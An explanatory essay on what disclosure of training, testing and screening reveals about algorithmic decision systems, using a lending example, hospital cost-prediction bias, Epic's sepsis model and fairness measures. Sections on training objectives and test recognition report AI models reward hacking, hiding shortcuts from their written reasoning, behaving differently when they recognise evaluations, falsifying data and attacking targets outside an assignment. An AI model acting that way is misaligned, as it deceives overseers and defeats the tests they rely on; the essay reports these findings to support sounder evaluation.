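A lender's description of how it trained its model can let an outsider infer how the model is likely to treat whole groups of people, and sometimes what the lender was trying to achieve. How much the outsider can infer depends on which of the engineers' choices the lender discloses.

### What the model predicts

The target variable is the quantity that engineers train a model to predict, which in the running example is default within two years. Suppose the lender's files also record how much it earned or lost on each of the 80,000 loans. The engineers could then train the same kind of network on the same borrowers and the same twenty facts to predict profit instead.

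The refused applicant had a 19% estimated probability of default, above the 15% cut-off. Suppose that of every 100 past borrowers like her, 19 defaulted and cost the lender £4,000 each, while the other 81 earned it £1,500 each. The lender gained £121,500 and lost £76,000, an average profit of £455 per loan. A second applicant is much less likely to default. Of every 100 borrowers like him, only 3 defaulted, also at a cost of £4,000 each, but the other 97 repaid early and earned the lender only £100 each. The lender gained £9,700 and lost £12,000, an average loss of £23 per loan.

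| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 19% | 3% |
| Decision if the model predicts default | Refuse | Lend |
| Expected profit | £455 | −£23 |
| Decision if the model predicts profit | Lend | Refuse |

If a repaid loan earns *G* and a default loses *L*, lending is profitable on average only when the probability of default is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). This cut-off is 27% for borrowers like the first applicant and 2.4% for borrowers like the second. A lender that predicts profit therefore in effect uses a different cut-off for each kind of borrower, and accepts a higher risk of default from those who pay it more.

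An outsider who knows only that the model's target is profit can infer that a good record may not help a customer who repays early. She also has a reason to check whether the model favours people who pay high interest because nobody else will lend to them. She cannot tell why the lender refused a particular person.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat decision-makers as imperfect agents of the public, who may design a system to suit themselves and use secrecy to hide that they did. They argue that regulators can usually require disclosure of key design parameters and the characteristics of training data without harming innovation or helping people game the system. This seems right for what the system is trained to predict, since an applicant can do little with the knowledge that a lender predicts profit. It is less clear for a full list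 of inputs, since an applicant who learned that the lender counts recent credit applications could space hers out.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of bias caused by the choice of target involves commercial software that American hospitals and insurers use to select patients with complex needs for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, which predicted what each patient's care would cost. Health systems took a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

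Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 White. The software scored every patient each year. The hospital automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the family doctors of those above the 55th to consider the programme for them. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' actual health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

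The software did not take race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on White patients who were just as ill. A vendor that tested only how well the software predicted costs would have found little wrong with it.

By the researchers' estimate, removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The paper's abstract words this as the percentage of Black patients who receive help, but that cannot be what the figures mean. The top 3% of about 100,000 yearly scores is some 3,000, whereas 46.5% of the 11,929 scores for Black patients would be more than 5,500.)

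The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients in its own national data and found the same bias. They then tried a new target that combined health with cost, and kept the rest of the training the same. This cut the bias, measured as the number of extra chronic illnesses Black patients had at a given score, by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication extends the finding beyond that centre, but still covers only one algorithm.

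Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers who lack a system's training data, objective and method can only guess why a disparity arises. An outsider who read that the software predicted cost could have suspected that people with poor access to care would look healthier than they were, but finding out whether this happened, and how badly, required the health records. Disclosing the prediction target mainly helps a regulator decide which test to demand, in this case a comparison with illness instead of cost.

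### Where the records came from and who is missing

Because the lender's records cover only people who received loans, an outsider can infer that the model is less reliable for the kind of applicant the lender used to refuse, but not which way it errs.

Suppose loan officers used to interview self-employed applicants and lend only to the most impressive. The self-employed borrowers in the records would then be unusually good payers. The twenty facts don't include what the officers learned in the interviews, so the network may treat self-employment as a sign of safety and approve people the officers would have turned away. If the officers had instead lent mainly to self-employed people whom other lenders had rejected, the network would probably reject too many other self-employed applicants.

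Engineers can also exclude people when they prepare the records. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich (2018), in *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality*, imagine a database query that returns 900 men and 100 women. An engineer who wants the model to select equal numbers of men and women could force that result at the end by making it far easier for a woman to be chosen. But they think it would be more effective to loosen the query slightly, which might return 1,000 men and 500 women. The lender's engineers may have kept only borrowers with five years of recorded addresses, which would have removed many young people and recent immigrants. An outsider could learn this from a one-sentence description of the query but not from the finished network.

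Labelling also matters, because somebody has to decide what counts as a default, such as three missed payments. If branch managers let familiar customers skip a payment without recording it, those customers will look more reliable than they were, and the network will favour people like them. A regulator who knows that staff discretion affected the labels can ask who benefited. Past human judgements can also bias hiring tools. Cofone and Strandburg recall a CV-screening tool developed by Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women. When Amazon tested the tool, it realised that the tool merely perpetuated the technology industry's existing bias.

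### What the model may use

A list of inputs establishes that the model makes no direct use of anything not on the list. If the lender's twenty facts do not include rent payments, the applicant's ten years of paying rent on time cannot have counted in her favour. She can learn this from the list without understanding the network.

She can conclude much less from the absence of sex or ethnicity, because other inputs may stand in for them. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a parole system that leaves out ethnic origin but keeps the number of previous offences, which may reflect biased policing. The health software was biased even though it had no information about race.

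*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that adding inputs to a model often fails to make it more accurate when its target is a poor substitute for what people care about. An input can improve predictions of the substitute and worsen predictions of the real thing. For example, where somebody lives may help to predict arrest because police patrol some districts more heavily, even if it does little to predict who commits crimes. An outsider therefore needs to know the target to judge the inputs.

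### What training rewards

The objective is the quantity that the training program is set up to minimise or maximise. It sets how much each kind of mistake counts. It is easy to confuse with the target, which is what the model predicts.

On the 20,000 held-out records, the lender's model wrongly put 1,200 reliable borrowers above the cut-off and missed 800 defaulters. Suppose another version would wrongly refuse 1,800 and miss only 500. It makes 2,300 mistakes instead of 2,000, so a lender that counts all mistakes equally will prefer the first version. But if the lender counts each missed defaulter as five mistakes, the first version scores 1,200 + 4,000 = 5,200 and the second 1,800 + 2,500 = 4,300. The lender will then prefer the second version and refuse 600 more people who would have repaid. Training makes this trade-off continually in small steps rather than by choosing between two finished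 versions, but the effect is similar. If the lender disclosed the weighting, the public would know that it was prepared to turn away up to five good customers to avoid one bad loan.

The objective may also affect behaviour that the engineers did not mean to change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such an accident at Google, involving a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In training, such a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes earn high scores through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which engineers call reward hacking. Google penalised shortcuts, but in this run it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too.

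Open discussion of shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it had improved a great deal.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% while words related to it were disappearing from the model's reasoning. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made them disappear. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

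The 61% drop was real, and a company could have published it in good faith. But only a reader who knew what the penalty covered could tell that the model was mentioning its shortcuts less often without having become more honest. A lender could make a similar mistake by training its network to shrink the gap between men and women on one set of records and then testing for a gap on the same set.

An organisation can also give a sincere but wrong account of its training if it has not noticed an error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning) describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of this reasoning to the scoring system while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models.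 OpenAI has admitted that, by mistake, its graders could also see the reasoning in some of its training. Redwood examines that disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

### Datasheets for datasets

The standard format for describing training data is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. It is a set of questions for a dataset's creators, in seven groups that roughly follow the stages of their work.

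| Group | What the questions cover | What the lender might have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the creators made the dataset | The records were kept for accounting, not for judging applicants |
| Composition | What each entry represents, and what is missing | Each entry is a loan, so people who were refused do not appear |
| Collection | How the data were acquired, by whom, over what period, and whether the people described knew | Borrowers typed in their own incomes, and staff checked one in ten |
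| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the creators changed, removed or labelled | Files with short address histories were dropped |
| Uses | Earlier uses, and anything that should limit future ones | The data are unsuitable for student loans |
| Distribution | Who else will receive the dataset | A sister company has a copy |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it and corrects errors | Nobody has updated it since 2022 |

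Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can spot problems while they can still change their plans, and then answer each group of questions at the relevant stage. They do not intend the questions as a checklist, and they say that datasheets are useful only if creators are as forthcoming as possible. The original questions do not specifically address security, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes additional ones that do.

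A datasheet describes a dataset, not the model that someone later builds from it. Even a complete datasheet for the hospital's records might have listed both costs and diagnoses without showing that a vendor would choose to predict costs. To cover all the choices discussed so far, the lender would also have to state its model's target, inputs and objective.

Dataset creators tend to leave out the information an investigator most needs. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that documentation in public repositories was most complete on uses, followed by motivation, and least complete on collection and processing, which were often not documented at all. These gaps are also hard to fill later. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapted the datasheet format for machine translation so that experts could describe datasets made by other people. It dropped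 every question on preprocessing and labelling because the experts would probably not know the answers. A lender that buys its records from a data broker may not know them either. Some laws now require developers to document their data, but developers cannot supply information that nobody recorded.

### Balanced data and accurate summaries

Organisations often cite balanced training data to reassure people, as the supplier of one British police force's face-recognition software did in court. Balance guards against the risk that a model may do badly with a group because it was trained on too few examples from that group, but it does not guarantee equal error rates across groups.

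Suppose the lender trains the network on 40,000 men and 40,000 women, but for years its staff recorded couples' joint loans under the husband's name. The women's credit histories will look short whether or not the women repay reliably, so the network has less information about them and will make more mistakes about them. Adding another 40,000 women with the same gap in their files would not help much.

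Balancing the data by race does not correct a badly chosen target either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* re-examined the choice between health costs and health needs using 1,024 patient records, balanced by race. The bias from using costs was still detectable in this sample because it came from what the records measured, not from how many there were for each group.

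Most outsiders will see only a summary of the data, because the records are private. In such cases, Abiteboul and Stoyanovich suggest that vendors publish statistical summaries, using methods that protect the people described. They also want vendors to explain how they produced the data and show that the data are fit for the particular use. Fitness is the hardest of these to show with a few statistics. The lender might truthfully report that it used 80,000 loans from 2015 to 2022, of which 8% ended in default. It might not mention that it let thousands of borrowers pause their payments during the pandemic and recorded none of the paused payments as missed. The 8% figure would then match the labels but understate how many borrowers had been unable to pay.

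## What disclosure of testing shows

A description of the training lets an outsider guess where a model may go wrong. Test results can confirm or correct the guess, because they record what the finished model did with particular cases. But tests for bias vary in sensitivity, from those that may expose almost any biased model to those that may expose hardly any.

### The number of cases

Suppose the lender checks 300 randomly chosen application forms and finds that its software misread none of them. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the software misread 1% of all forms, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rough rule, finding no failures in *n* cases gives an upper limit of 3/*n*, so the lender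 would need to check 3,000 forms and find no mistakes to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

The rule works only if the cases are independent, meaning that a mistake on one form doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. If 30 people filled in ten forms each, and the software can't read some people's handwriting, the lender has effectively tested 30 cases rather than 300, and the limit is nearly 10%.

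Test results are less reliable for small groups. The lender's model was right about 90% of its 20,000 held-out records, and with so many cases chance could have moved that figure by only about half a percentage point. But perhaps only 60 of those borrowers were over 75, and the model was wrong about three of them. That 5% error rate is lower than the 10% for all borrowers, but three errors among 60 people fit a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so the lender does not know whether its model is more or less accurate for older borrowers than for the rest. A reader who sees only "5%" cannot tell how uncertain it is, because 300 errors among 6,000 people would give the same percentage and much stronger evidence.

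### The number of attempts

Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing the lender's test by luck. If the engineers test one model and it passes, that is reassuring. If they build 20 unacceptable versions and test each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The lender can then publish only a successful test, and its report will look like that of a lender whose first model passed.

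The 64% figure assumes that chance affects each version's result independently. If the versions are very similar, or the engineers test them all on the same records, the chance is lower. But each time the engineers adjust the model after seeing its results on those records, they fit it a little more closely to them, and the results gradually stop showing how the model performs on unseen cases. Engineers usually address this by setting aside another batch of records until they have chosen a final version, then testing that version on the batch once.

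The same arithmetic can make an unbiased model look biased. If the lender compares 20 groups, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. So a reader needs to know how many comparisons the lender made and how many versions it tried. Neither number is visible in the finished model. Selbst and Barocas include "paths considered but not taken" among the parts of the process that cannot be seen in a model, and the versions that failed are among those paths.

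### What the word "passed" is worth

Suppose a regulator learns only that the lender's model passed a test for bias. From experience with similar lenders, it thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that the model was biased. Bayes' rule gives the chance after the pass:

P(biased | pass) = P(pass | biased) × P(biased) / P(pass)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are biased, and that the test clears 90% of the 800 unbiased models.

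| | Test that catches 90% of biased models | Test that catches 30% of biased models |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased models that pass | 720 | 720 |
| Biased models that pass | 20 | 140 |
| Chance that a model that passed is biased | 20/740, about 3% | 140/860, about 16% |

Passing the stronger test nearly rules out bias. Passing the weaker one lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance of bias only from 20% to 16%, which is too small a change to be of much use. A test may even be irrelevant to the bias in question. If the lender compared men with women and the regulator is worried about ethnicity, models with an ethnic bias may pass just as often as models without one. In that case, the chance of ethnic bias stays at 20%.

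The catch rate depends partly on how many people the test includes. If the lender rejects any model that is wrong about more than 10% of tested borrowers over 75, a model whose true error rate for this group is 15% would still pass 18% of the time with 60 such borrowers in the test, but less than 0.1% of the time with 600. Repeated attempts also lower the catch rate. If the lender may run the stronger test five times on fresh samples and report the best result, 41% of biased models will pass, and a model that passes will still have a 9% chance of being biased.

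Lenders rarely know how often their test catches a biased system, but they could estimate it. Their engineers could build, say, 30 versions of the system, each with a deliberate bias large enough to matter, run the usual test on each, and count how many fail. The estimate would cover only the kinds of bias the engineers thought of, but it would give a regulator far more information than a statement that the system passed.

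### Whether the test measures what matters

A large, honestly run test can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers call this a validity problem, and the lender's headline accuracy figure of 90% is an example. Suppose 1,600 of the 20,000 held-out borrowers defaulted. The model put 800 of them above the cut-off, along with 1,200 borrowers who repaid, so it was right about 18,000 people, or 90%. A lender that approved everybody without using a model would have been right about 18,400, or 92%.

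The model may still be worth having. If the lender again counts each missed defaulter as five mistakes, approving everyone results in 8,000 mistakes and using the model results in 5,200. Overall accuracy does not show this benefit. It also does not show that 1,200 of the 2,000 people the model would have refused, or 60%, went on to repay, which might matter more to applicants.

The recorded outcome can also be an invalid measure, as health costs were for the hospital software. A sepsis detection model raised a similar problem, and in that case outsiders could compare their own results with the vendor's.

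### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, built a model that repeatedly scores patients on their risk of sepsis so that staff can act early. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, so any weakness in its predictions was not due to a shortage of cases.

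Epic's fact sheet reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They got 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

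In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says Epic and the researchers defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code records what the hospital charged for. It may be missing if nobody recognised the illness, and it is a poor guide to when the illness began.

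Timing matters because the model is supposed to give a warning. According to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the Michigan team left out scores that flagged patients after a clinician had already intervened. Such a score may be correct, but it comes too late to be useful. The unit of counting matters for much the same reason. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* distinguishes tests that judge each patient once, for example by their highest score, from tests that judge every prediction. If a patient is scored every hour for five days, one high score among the 120 may count as a success in the first kind of test, even if the other 119 were low.

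Results also varied widely between hospitals. The same study reports that earlier outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure. A hospital could not have told from the fact sheet where in that range its own results would fall.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first used the same fixed weights at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second as a different kind of model, which each hospital trains on its own patients using Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. Both changes respond to the earlier criticisms and seem to have helped. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92.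 These figures are not strictly comparable with Michigan's 0.63, since the patients were different, but it would be unfair to cite the 2021 result against the current model.

The second version's performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most of its alerts were false. A model can have a high area under the curve and still give mostly false alerts, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly sounds for 15% of the others. In a hospital where 70 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, it sounds correctly for 56 and wrongly for about 140, so 29% of alerts are right. In a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, it sounds correctly for 16 and wrongly for 147, so only 10% are right. The alarm distinguishes patients equally well in both hospitals, but nurses in the second will learn to ignore it much sooner. *Transforming sepsis management*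 therefore calls for reporting the share of alerts that are right alongside the area under the curve, at the alert level a hospital would use.

The multicentre study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients and notes that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. The same advice would suit a small lender that buys its model from a supplier, because a supplier's test on the customers of large city banks is weak evidence of how well the model works for farmers.

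### Drift

Even a test on the right people can go out of date when the mix of people changes, which engineers call drift. In 2021 Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported that the Michigan hospital had switched off the sepsis model in April 2020, when the pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began to raise spurious alerts. Wong and colleagues had tested the model on patients from before the pandemic, so they could not have detected this problem.

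The problem is especially awkward for the lender because its model predicts default within two years. Suppose that in the test, 10% of the borrowers the model gave a 10% chance of default did default. Interest rates then rise, and 14% of such borrowers default. The lender will not have the full figures until two years after it made the loans, and a test finished today can only describe loans at least that old. Meanwhile, it can watch for early signs, such as more missed first payments or a rise in applicants' average debts. These would give it a reason to retest but would not show how wrong the model had become.

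Using a model also changes the records for its next test. Once the lender refuses everyone above 15%, it stops learning whether such people would have repaid. A doctor who acts on the sepsis model's alert may prevent the illness, and the alert then counts as a false alarm. The model could therefore score worse on a later test because it had helped. To interpret a series of test results, a reader has to know how staff were using the model's output when the records were collected.

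### Models that recognise a test

The lender's neural network returns the same estimate for the same twenty facts, whether they come from a test or a real application. But some organisations now use language models in decisions, and the free text these models process may contain clues that a test case is invented.

Suppose the lender has a language model read applicants' letters about missed payments and recommend whether to lend. Testers send it 1,000 pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's name. In ordinary use, the model recommends refusal six percentage points more often for names common in one ethnic group. When it detects a fairness test, it treats both names alike. If it detects the test in half the pairs, the testers will measure a gap of three points. Sending more pairs would reduce random error but would not correct this underestimate.

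The example is invented, but awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some behavioural tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 model by reading its written reasoning. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of these tests in which o3 mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that included no alignment training.

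The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists this among the card's main findings, along with the new models scoring about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground. The scores alone don't establish that, but they are weaker evidence of alignment than they would be if awareness had stayed the same, since the new model may have behaved well in more of the tests because it recognised them.

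OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, an outside group. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for an older model, GPT-5.5. In one simulated task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs whose instructions explained the harm that false data would do. By the rule of three, no failures in 20,000 runs would put the failure rate below 0.015%, but only for more runs of the same kind. Given the model's awareness of being tested and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

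Testers can partly address this problem by separating the cases in which the model mentions a test. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continue 54,218 past coding tasks. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for the new model and 73 times for the old one. The new model mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and the old one in 2.8%, so awareness of being tested might have explained the improvement. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being tested, the new model still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the old one.

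That evidence is useful, but it covers only awareness that the model puts into words. Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that its model mentioned tests less often than the previous model did, but could often tell them from real use without saying so. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% by the time o3 was released, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its other reasons. OpenAI was still working on how to tell which explanation was right.

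Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in some simulated security exercises. The model often considered whether the exercise was simulated. The institute noted that the results would be weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world if it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the exercise was simulated.

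These tests mostly concern sabotage, deception and unauthorised actions, and it is less clear how far a model's recognising that it is being tested distorts a bias test like the lender's. A developer should at least report how often the model mentioned being tested. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests on its model Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognised them as tests, according to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2025). Publishing such results with a warning about this recognition seems better, since readers can then judge how much to discount them.

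### What a usable test report contains

The best-known format for reporting tests is the model card, a short document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a companion to the datasheet. The card identifies the model and its intended uses, describes the test data and measures, and gives results for different groups and combinations of groups. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. The results by age and sex showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other people.

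Checking combinations of groups is worthwhile, but it can leave few cases in some of them. If the lender divides its 20,000 test records by two sexes, six age bands and five ethnic groups, the 60 combinations will average 333 people each, and some may contain only a handful. Readers couldn't see this from a card that gives percentages without counts. Model cards also have no heading for the number of versions that failed or for the test's catch rate, and developers often leave parts of them blank.

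A report that a regulator could use would need at least the following.

| Item | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | We tested version 7 in February and have used it unchanged since March |
| Outcome | Default means three missed payments within two years |
| Cases | 20,000 loans, chosen at random from those we granted between 2015 and 2022; we have no outcomes for people we refused |
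| Counts | The model would have refused 1,200 of 18,400 people who repaid, and approved 800 of 1,600 who defaulted |
| Groups | Over-75s: 3 errors among 60 people, so the true rate could be from 1% to 14% |
| Pass mark | What counted as a pass, and the date on which we fixed it |
| Attempts | Six earlier versions failed; we tested version 7 once, on records we had not used before |
| Catch rate | The test exposed 27 of 30 versions that we had deliberately biased |
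| Signs of recognition | For a language model, how often it mentioned being tested, and the results with and without those cases |
| Next test | In six months, or sooner if early missed payments rise by a fifth |

The entry on attempts is probably the most valuable and also the one the lender least wants to disclose, because without it readers can only guess how much luck contributed to the result.

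The report also needs a record of corrections. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra opens with a dated log of changes. In an entry for 22 September, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI explains that it revised the model's results on a set of health questions because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly. Without that entry, someone who had relied on the first figures could not tell why they had changed.

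## What disclosure of screening shows

A test measures something about a model. In screening, an organisation also decides which fault to look for, how much of it to accept, and what to do if the model exceeds that limit. Outsiders can judge how demanding the screening was if the organisation discloses these decisions, but not if it says only that the model passed.

### The four-fifths rule

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its model disadvantages one of two ethnic groups. It measures the disparity in approvals by the impact ratio, as New York City's hiring audits do. The model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 420 of 1,000 in the other. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, so the impact ratio is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70.

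The best-known threshold for this ratio is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination, so the lender's model fails.

The lender could raise the ratio to 0.80 by approving 60 more people in the disadvantaged group. It could also do so by refusing 75 more people in the favoured group, since 420 is 80% of 525, but this would help nobody. The new ratio is the same in both cases, so a report should give the approval rates too. The rates also show disparities that the ratio hides. If a lender approves 96% of one group and 88% of another, the ratio is 0.92, well above 0.80, but the second group is three times as likely to be refused.

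The threshold is also a choice. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that examined the American lending platform Upstart, used 0.90 instead of 0.80. It argued that smaller disparities are worth investigating in an automated model because engineers can build alternatives and measure their effects fairly precisely, which is much harder with a hiring test. The lender's revised model in the earlier example approved 58% of men and 51% of women, a ratio of 0.88, so it passes at 0.80 but fails at 0.90.

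A threshold can also make improvement easier. In an example from Relman Colfax, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender that refused to let any group's ratio fall would have to reject this model. With a threshold of 0.90, it could accept the slight loss for women.

The result also depends on the comparison group. Suppose a lender approves 42% of Black applicants, 50% of white applicants and 60% of Asian applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 if the lender divides by the highest rate, but 0.84 if it divides by the rate for white applicants, as many American lenders do.

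Outside the mortgage business, American lenders usually do not know their applicants' race and have to estimate it. Upstart estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% of being white counted half toward each group. The monitor left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. A reader who saw only that "all tested groups" had passed would not know that these applicants had been left out.

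### Passing on one measure and failing on another

Approval rates don't reflect which applicants would have repaid. Other measures do, and they can conflict even when the lender has made no mistake. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in a 2017 study of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

Four quantities matter here. The base rate is the share of a group that defaults. Precision is the share of refused people who would in fact have defaulted. The miss rate is the share of defaulters whom the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers whom it refuses. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the precision and *m* the miss rate, then:

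False positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

The formula follows from counting refusals. The model correctly refuses a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group and makes (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong refusals for each correct one. Dividing the share wrongly refused by the share of reliable borrowers, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have different base rates, a model with the same precision and miss rate for both must have different false positive rates, unless it wrongly refuses nobody or catches no defaulters.

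Suppose half of one group and a fifth of the other default, and the model has 80% precision and a 20% miss rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters the model refuses | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers the model refuses | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
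| Approval rate | 50% | 80% |

The lender can truthfully report that a refusal is equally likely to be correct in either group, even though the model is four times as likely to refuse a reliable borrower in group A as one in group B. The impact ratio is 0.63, so the model also fails the four-fifths rule.

The lender could equalise the false positive rates by refusing another 120 reliable borrowers in group B. Precision for group B would fall to 50%, and nobody in group A would be better off. A more accurate model might narrow the gap more usefully, but as long as the model makes mistakes and the base rates differ, the lender has to decide which inequality matters most.

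American lenders make this choice in different ways. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Some lenders used impact ratios, but one compared the model's predictions for each group with that group's past default rate and considered the model low-risk if it did not worsen the existing disparity. The model in the table could easily pass that check.

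*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, used another measure, the profit on loans to each group. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, the loans it makes to that group should be more profitable. Loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. By this measure, the lender was harder on women than on men, but not harder on Black borrowers. The lender could correct the underlying errors by including race and gender in its risk model, but that would break fair-lending law.

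A lender should therefore disclose which measure it chose and whether it chose that measure before seeing the results. Publishing the numbers of correct and mistaken approvals and refusals for each group in the test records would be even more useful, because a regulator could then calculate the other error rates itself.

### Combined groups

A model can treat men and women equally, and two ethnic groups equally, yet treat some combinations of sex and ethnicity very badly.

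| Approvals | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group A | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 60% |
| Ethnic group B | 200 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 60% |
| Both ethnic groups | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for sex and 1.00 for ethnicity, but the model approves 80% of men in group A and 40% of women in that group, a ratio of 0.50.

Michael Kearns and colleagues called this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result. They proposed a contest in which two programs repeatedly take turns. One searches for the combination of characteristics that the model treats worst, and the other adjusts the model to treat that group better. They proved that the search is impractically slow in the worst case, but found that ordinary learning methods worked well enough on real data.

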